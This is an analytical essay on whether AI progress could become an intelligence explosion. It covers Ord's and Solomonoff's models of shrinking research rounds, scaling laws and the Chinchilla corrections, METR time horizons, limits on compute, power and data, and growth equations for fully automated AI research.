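Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but never singular. This conclusion needs both his theorem and the claim that real rounds have a minimum length, because the theorem applies to idealised rounds that could in principle become arbitrarily short. He supports that claim with examples rather than measurements, but it is hard to see how anyone could train and test an AI system instantly.

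### Models with shrinking rounds

The idea that rounds would shorten is much older than Ord's theorem. Vinge included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Eight years earlier, Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who studied how machines can learn from data, had put a similar idea into equations.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall faster if more computer scientists worked on it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years. He wrote c for the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and set it to 1 at the start. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for yearly spending on artificial scientists. His two equations were

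dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = ac

with a equal to about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c is 1. The first equation means that spending adds scientists, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that more scientists make computing get cheaper faster. Together they give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c², this growth is much like growth with a p of 2, so c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive amount of spending. If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21 years with a hundredth.

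Solomonoff thought that in forty years, 100 million dollars would buy machines equal to 10,000 human computer scientists. Spending another 10 million dollars a year would then bring the "infinity point" after about 11 more years, or around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. A century's worth of discoveries on the scale of relativity, lasers and large digital computers might then arrive in a single year.

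Ord retells the model as a series of rounds. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the artificial researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The rounds sum to four years, as in Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed. The series meets both conditions of the theorem, so the infinity does not depend on treating progress as continuous. But the demands on the engineers soon become absurd, because the eleventh round would take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, and each would have to include designing, making and installing a faster chip. Ord adds that people have only kept chips improving by using more and more labour and capital, which the series leaves out.

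Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how much of this feedback was necessary. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, as when one discovery halves the work a program has to do and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. Computing power then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but it becomes infinite in a finite time if computers create the knowledge at a rate proportional to their power.

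He thought the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. When he made computing power proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and no longer reached infinity in a finite time. It did so again when he made computing power proportional to the square of knowledge. The square is plausible, because it would apply if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

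Ord restates this finding in terms of how machine speed grows over the generations. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on of the first round's length, and infinitely many of them don't fit into a finite time. If it is n² times as fast, rounds take 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, and infinitely many fit into about 1.6 times the length of the first. Computing speed therefore doesn't have to grow exponentially with each generation, but it does have to grow without limit, and every part of the round has to speed up with it.

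### Phases and ceilings

If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, A levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. This assumes that each round raises A by about the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear.

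Suppose that each round makes AI 20% better, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If the rounds could shorten forever, infinitely many would fit into ten years and A would become infinite. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach this minimum after a little over nine years and 24 rounds, when A is about 80 times its starting value. Until then, A follows exactly the same curve as in the first case, but afterwards it grows more slowly than that curve. By the end of year 10, A has risen about 410-fold, compared with about sixfold if every round had taken a year.

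Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition would never count this as an intelligence explosion. But the first nine years would be self-sustaining acceleration if chips and human labour stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues' definition would fit the later period best. With month-long rounds, AI makes as much progress in three months as it would have made in three years at the old pace, even though the growth rate has stopped rising.

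Many discussions assume that only the limits of intelligence itself could end the rise. Ord lists several places where it might stop, some of them much lower:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and chaotic systems might still defeat its predictions.
- Intelligence may depend on resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
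- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may use its computing power much less well than some other kind of system would.
- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially things that people cannot easily put into words.
- Limitations in the AI that starts the process may stall it before it reaches any of these limits.

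The list matters for predicting the outcome of an explosion. Two explosions that began with different designs or data could end at different levels, and one that reached the limits of neural networks might still fall far short of perfect reasoning. But Ord does not estimate how high any of these ceilings is, so the list does not show that the curve would flatten near the human level.

AI progress can also become dangerous without any change in the shape of its growth curve. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, in which AI reaches in one year the level that people alone would have reached in ten. If progress was exponential before, it still is. A doubling that took a year now takes about five weeks, and so does each doubling after it. By Cunningham and colleagues' definition this is not an explosion, and once the new pace is established it is not an acceleration either.

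People would still have to deal with a decade of change every year. Ord thinks faster AI research would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, and would leave companies less time to deliberate. If laboratories released new models as often as before, each release would be a much larger jump, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A three-month lead over a competitor would also amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could make it decisive.

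## What scaling deep learning delivers while people do the research

For most of the past decade, AI companies have improved their models largely by *scaling*, which means training larger networks on more data with more compute. People designed the networks, bought the chips and ran the experiments. Progress in those years therefore shows how fast AI can improve without the feedback that an intelligence explosion depends on.

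### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

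A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that if designers divide the compute well between model size and data, the loss follows a simple rule:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

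Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The network's proportions mattered far less than its size, and changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had hardly any effect. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

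These gains were small but predictable, so a company could use cheap training runs to estimate what an expensive one would achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also advised how to divide a larger budget between model size and data. With ten times the compute, a company should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens.

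Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had judged short training partly from the middle of long runs, when the adjustments were still large. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked worse than it was.

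Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, over seven points better than Gopher.

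### The Hoffmann formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, the part that scaling can remove.

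The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) lacked the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. Their refitted formula matched these runs much better than the original did.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
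| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Some of the error arose because Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting software also stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which strengthens the paper's main advice.

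The table uses the corrected constants to show what happens when a company multiplies both Chinchilla's parameters (N) and its data (D) by ten, then by ten again. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so each step uses a hundred times as much compute as the last.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times both | A hundred times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
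| Compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Loss due to model size | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.848 |

A hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44% of the reducible loss (about 50% with the original constants). The total loss falls by only 4.4%, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.2%. The next hundredfold increase removes less than half as much loss.

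Halving the reducible loss takes seven times the parameters and seven times the data, and therefore 49 times the compute. Each further halving takes another factor of 49. If a company's compute budget started at the amount used to train Chinchilla and grew by that amount every year, the company would reach the first halving after 48 years and the second after another 2,352. Reducing the loss by the same proportion each year therefore requires exponential growth in parameters, data and compute.

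These figures are extrapolations, since nearly all the runs used to fit the formula were much smaller than Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The size of the reducible loss is also uncertain, because the standard error on E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss.

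A drop of a few per cent in the total loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. Most tokens are easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and a model that has mastered these can improve further only on harder ones, such as those in the next line of a proof. The formula predicts the loss, but not which abilities will improve or by how much.

### Where recent gains have come from

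The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that pace, a 49-fold increase takes between 2.4 and 2.8 years.

Better algorithms have added to this. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If the gains from algorithms and from added compute multiply, a company could train each year as though it had about eleven times as much compute as the year before.

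That product is a rough guide at best. GPT-2 was a small model by current standards, and some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the leading companies as one of the biggest unknowns. They also note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, so it might slow if compute stopped growing.

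Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

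Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may be temporary, because companies started by using little compute for it. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for learning to predict text and one for reinforcement learning. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by about 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. For this reason, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

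A company can also use more compute when a model runs. *Reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can have a model try a problem several times. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success and software can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts give a 65% chance of solving the problem and 44 give a 99% chance. But a user who needs 44 attempts has to pay for all of them on every new task, whereas a company pays for training once and can then use the improved model everywhere.

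### METR's time horizon

Loss is a poor guide to ability, so researchers also measure what models can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it at 50% and 80% reliability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. People with relevant expertise first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form:

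chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of h. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of three hours or less.

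The horizons below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Across that interval, the doubling time could be anywhere from 5.6 months to 3.5, so the trend could look either steady or sharply faster depending on this one measurement.

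METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The slowdown predicted on LessWrong had not appeared by then, although the prediction covers the period to the end of 2027.

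In the same update, the models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the idea that reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer.

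Critics had long said that METR's tasks were too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software scores every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace human workers. That goes too far, since moving from tasks that take people minutes to tasks of the same kind that take days is a real change, but the chart alone doesn't show how far that change extends to ordinary jobs.

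Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

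Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knew the project might finish up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap would matter less if both measures grew at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, forecasts based on the chart would be badly wrong. But the data cover only four months at one company. Staff may also give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved.

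### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best explain all the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A test is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Some of the models that took each test also took others, so the index can compare an early model with a recent one even if they never took the same test.

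ECI scores have risen steadily for years. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five more ECI points. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the index would rise by about 17 points a year. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship still holds for models more capable than those used to find it.

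The index also has the problem Chalmers faced when he had to choose a scale for intelligence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The shape of the line on the chart is therefore weak evidence of whether ability itself is growing steadily or accelerating.

Anthropic's recent models have produced such a bend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

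Others disagree about the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He also argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If METR is right, the period in which people alone drove AI progress was already ending at Anthropic in 2026.

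### Whether scaling leads to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for scaling in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came out four years later, to a smart high-school student. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown about threefold a year over that period, or about tenfold a year combined. Companies had also removed obvious handicaps, for example by letting models use tools and work through a problem in steps. He thought another jump of the same size by 2027 would make AGI "strikingly plausible".

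More recent versions of the argument rely less on school ages and more on measured task lengths. The LessWrong post argued that a tenfold yearly rise in the time horizon suggests a median of about three years until AGI. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects that take people months by mid-2028. These extrapolations are easier to defend because they concern AI research rather than every human ability.

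The trend has fallen short of some forecasts. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. METR's update puts the horizon at about a week. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. This suggests that forecasters who correctly expect exponential growth can still get the dates wrong if they assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

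Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, denies that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan, and an understanding of the physical world. A four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large model's training text contains, and much of what the child has learned never appears in text. LeCun thinks AI needs a different kind of network that learns from video and similar data to predict the consequences of actions.

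He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces its answer one token at a time. If each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, the model gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. The reply is that reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so one bad step doesn't have to ruin the answer. And if training cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the model can take 1,000 steps with about the same chance of success. This may help explain how models with only slightly lower losses can do much longer tasks.

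The rise in task length from four minutes to a working week is strong evidence against the claim that accumulating errors make long tasks impossible. LeCun's point about memory has held up better. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale for AGI, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories, despite the huge increase in compute between them.

Ord's objection is about cost. In his essay *The Scaling Paradox*, he argued that progress had been fast despite very poor returns to scaling because companies had increased their spending so quickly. On this view, the impressive progress of the past decade came partly from rising budgets, and it will slow when budget growth slows.

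Defenders of scaling can answer that customers pay for what a model can do, and that small reductions in loss have produced valuable abilities. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. If efficiency kept improving 2.5-fold a year, it could provide a 49-fold gain in about four years without any extra compute. Neither reply removes Ord's concern, because researchers achieved those efficiency gains while the number of researchers and the amount of compute they had were also multiplying.

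Some of this dispute comes from using "scaling" in two senses. It can mean training ever larger networks to predict text, but the companies no longer rely on that alone, since their best models also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. It can also mean spending more on whatever methods work. In that sense, the claim that scaling leads to AGI is close to saying that well-funded research will eventually succeed, which LeCun could accept. His disagreement is over whether the missing methods are small additions to today's networks or a replacement for them.

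### Limits on the inputs

Spending on compute cannot keep growing several-fold a year for long, because the world economy is too small to support it. A company that spent $1 billion on compute and then tripled its spending every year would be spending $243 billion after five years and $59 trillion after ten, about half of the world's annual output. Chan and colleagues write that the leading companies already use more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Investors will keep supplying this capital only while they expect AI to earn it back.

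Electric power grows even more slowly than capital. Suppose that the largest training run needs four times as much compute each year but takes the same number of months, and that chips do 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year. The power needed for the largest run would then almost triple each year. If it started at 100 megawatts, it would reach about 19,000 megawatts after five years, roughly the output of nineteen large nuclear reactors. Companies could spread a run over several sites or make it last longer, but both options have limits.

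The supply of advanced chips depends on factories that take years to build. For a while, AI companies' compute can grow faster than that supply because they can buy chips that would otherwise go to other customers. Once they have most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip output and quality increase.

Human-written data may run short sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply that a model with ten trillion parameters should be trained on about 292 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as Chinchilla was. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Companies have partly avoided this limit by having models generate their own practice material and learn from whether their attempts succeed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research attributing most algorithmic progress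 to methods that extract more from the same data.

Practice material of this kind is plentiful for programming and mathematics, but METR's results on judgement suggest it may be much harder to make for other work. In biology, checking a model's answer might mean waiting for a laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore severely limit some abilities while barely affecting others.

None of these limits seems likely to stop progress immediately. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold the company back over the next twelve months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Over ten years, however, compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year unless the economy that pays for it also starts to grow much faster.

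### Why the hypothesis depends on scaling

Exponential progress is not an intelligence explosion if it depends on people supplying exponentially growing inputs. If the companies stopped adding chips and staff, an explosion in Tadepalli's sense would continue to accelerate, because AI's own contributions would drive it. Ordinary scaling would lose its main source of growth. Algorithms would still improve for a time, but Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

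Scaling matters to the hypothesis because it might produce an AI that can supply that effort. The AI would have to reach the required level of ability before its makers ran short of power, money or data, but it would not have to be an AGI, and its makers would not have to keep multiplying their compute for decades.

AI research is a good target for this because many of its results are easy to measure, such as whether a change to the training code lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks of this kind. The remaining work, such as deciding which experiments to run and which results to trust, looks more like the test-design task that every model failed in November 2026.

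## How automated AI research could make progress feed on itself

Suppose a company had an AI model that could do all of its software research as well as its staff can. The feedback would then run in a loop:

1. The company runs as many copies of the model as its chips allow, and the copies do research.
2. Some of their discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same ability takes less compute.
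3. The company applies these discoveries to the chips it already has. It can run more copies of the model or train a more capable one.
4. The larger or better workforce makes the next round of discoveries.

No step needs a new chip or a new employee. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that software progress could plausibly keep getting faster in this way even if hardware stayed the same.

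Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Imagine that a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI researcher, and they take a year to double algorithmic efficiency, so that the company can then run 2,000. If the second doubling takes twice as much work as the first, the 2,000 copies also need a year, and progress continues at the old rate. If it takes only 50% more work, they finish in nine months. If it takes three times as much, they need eighteen months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

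Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain of elasticities. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the AI's capability by some percentage, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by some percentage. Multiplying the two numbers gives the strength of what they call the *core feedback loop*, so a low value for either one weakens the loop. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 3, the strength is 1.5. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is negative if earlier work has used up the easy ideas. If that effect is −0.2, the total is 1.3. Progress accelerates by itself as long as the total is above 1.

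The loop also requires only the ability to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as opposed to the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI could become far better at making training more efficient without becoming much better at law or nursing. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, but the economy might not grow faster. They think a narrow acceleration would probably still reach mathematics and much of programming, because answers in those fields are easy to check.

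### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, a term that Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, but they disagree on how much of the work AI has to do.

Ord uses the term very broadly, to cover cases where people still do almost all of the research as well as cases where AI does all of it. The AI may modify itself or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, speed up progress by a fixed amount, or fizzle out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other writers require a feedback loop or an acceleration but not full automation. In its loosest sense, the term means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include computers that help engineers design computer chips.

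People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, even when they agree on the facts. It has begun in Ord's sense, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but not in Favaro and Clark's sense, because people still do part of the research.

Neither sense implies that progress would accelerate. A company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow if discoveries got harder fast enough. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They also separate *automatability*, when AI could match human researchers' improvements at the same cost, from actual automation, which regulation or slow adoption might delay.

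### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers a leading company could run on the chips it has today. They put OpenAI's capacity at roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is about one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the size of the workforce:

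10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. A day's research might take ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would need about as much compute to run as today's models. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for its customers. And it measures effort rather than results, since 20 million researchers who all had the same idea would make little more progress than one. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, there would still be 20,000 AI researchers, more than any of these companies employs.

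The workforce would then grow as models became more efficient to run. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the price of running a model with a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same budget would support 100 times as many automated researchers after between about eight months and just over two years. By their account, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But part of the fall in price came from better hardware, and that part would not continue if the company kept its old chips.

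### The standard model

Most mathematical models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The two exponents describe different kinds of diminishing returns.

The first, λ, sets how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. In Jones's theory it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The second exponent, β, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before.

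Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, δL^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Steady exponential progress therefore needs a growing workforce, with L^λ rising in proportion to A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of L. This ratio, λ/β, is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.4, efficiency doubles 1.4 times for every doubling of the workforce.

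Automation changes the equation because the workforce now depends on efficiency. If the company devotes a fixed amount of compute, C, to running AI researchers, their number is

L = CA

since doubling efficiency halves the compute that each one needs. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in the last pair of brackets is constant, so this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p with a growth exponent of

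p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which then supports r further doublings of efficiency. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the direct effect of past discoveries is 1 − β and the core feedback loop is λ, which also add up to p.

The notation can mislead, because Ord writes r for the growth exponent, which is p here. The two quantities always cross 1 together, since

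p − 1 = β(r − 1)

but they are equal elsewhere only if β is 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2 and p is only 1.3. Anyone who took that 2 for the growth exponent would expect A to become infinite more than three times too soon.

The step L = CA is exact only if A measures how efficiently a company can run its models. The published estimates of r measure how efficiently it can train them, and a gain in training efficiency gives the company a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the two gains are equally valuable to research, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. They note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would be worth more than they assume. But nobody has measured how much an AI's research improves as it becomes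 more capable.

### How fast the model runs

Chan and colleagues used this model to estimate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. They took the exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. Averaged over three fields of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39.

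The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues used the recent pace of software progress, 4.5 months. To become ten times as fast, progress needs about 8.5 doublings. They rounded this up to nine and added the times together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

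After that, AI would make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The result is less precise than it sounds. In this model, the pace at time t is the starting pace divided by 1 − t/T, where T is the date at which A becomes infinite. With these exponents, T is 19 months. The pace doubles after nine and a half months, reaches ten times its starting value after 17, and reaches a hundred times after nearly 19. The tenfold mark comes less than two months before the equation breaks down, when a doubling takes about 16 days. A single large training run now takes three months or more.

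The tenfold figure also applies only to the end of the period. The 8.5 doublings would have taken about 38 months at 4.5 months each, so progress over the 17 months averages a little more than twice its earlier pace.

A λ of 1.40 is a more serious problem. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but in Jones's theory the speed can at most double. Ho and Whitfill admit that such a value is unrealistic. They hope that their data can still give a reasonably good estimate of the ratio r, even though the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. This hope is reasonable for judging whether progress would accelerate at all, but not for judging how fast, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β.

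The table shows how much the choice matters. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

| λ | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to tenfold pace | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 | 19 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% | 23 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 89% | 37 | 41 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.47 | 72% | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 89% | 37 | 41 |

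If λ falls to the highest value that Jones's theory allows and r stays the same, progress takes 23 months to reach the tenfold pace instead of 17. With a λ of 0.6, it takes more than three years.

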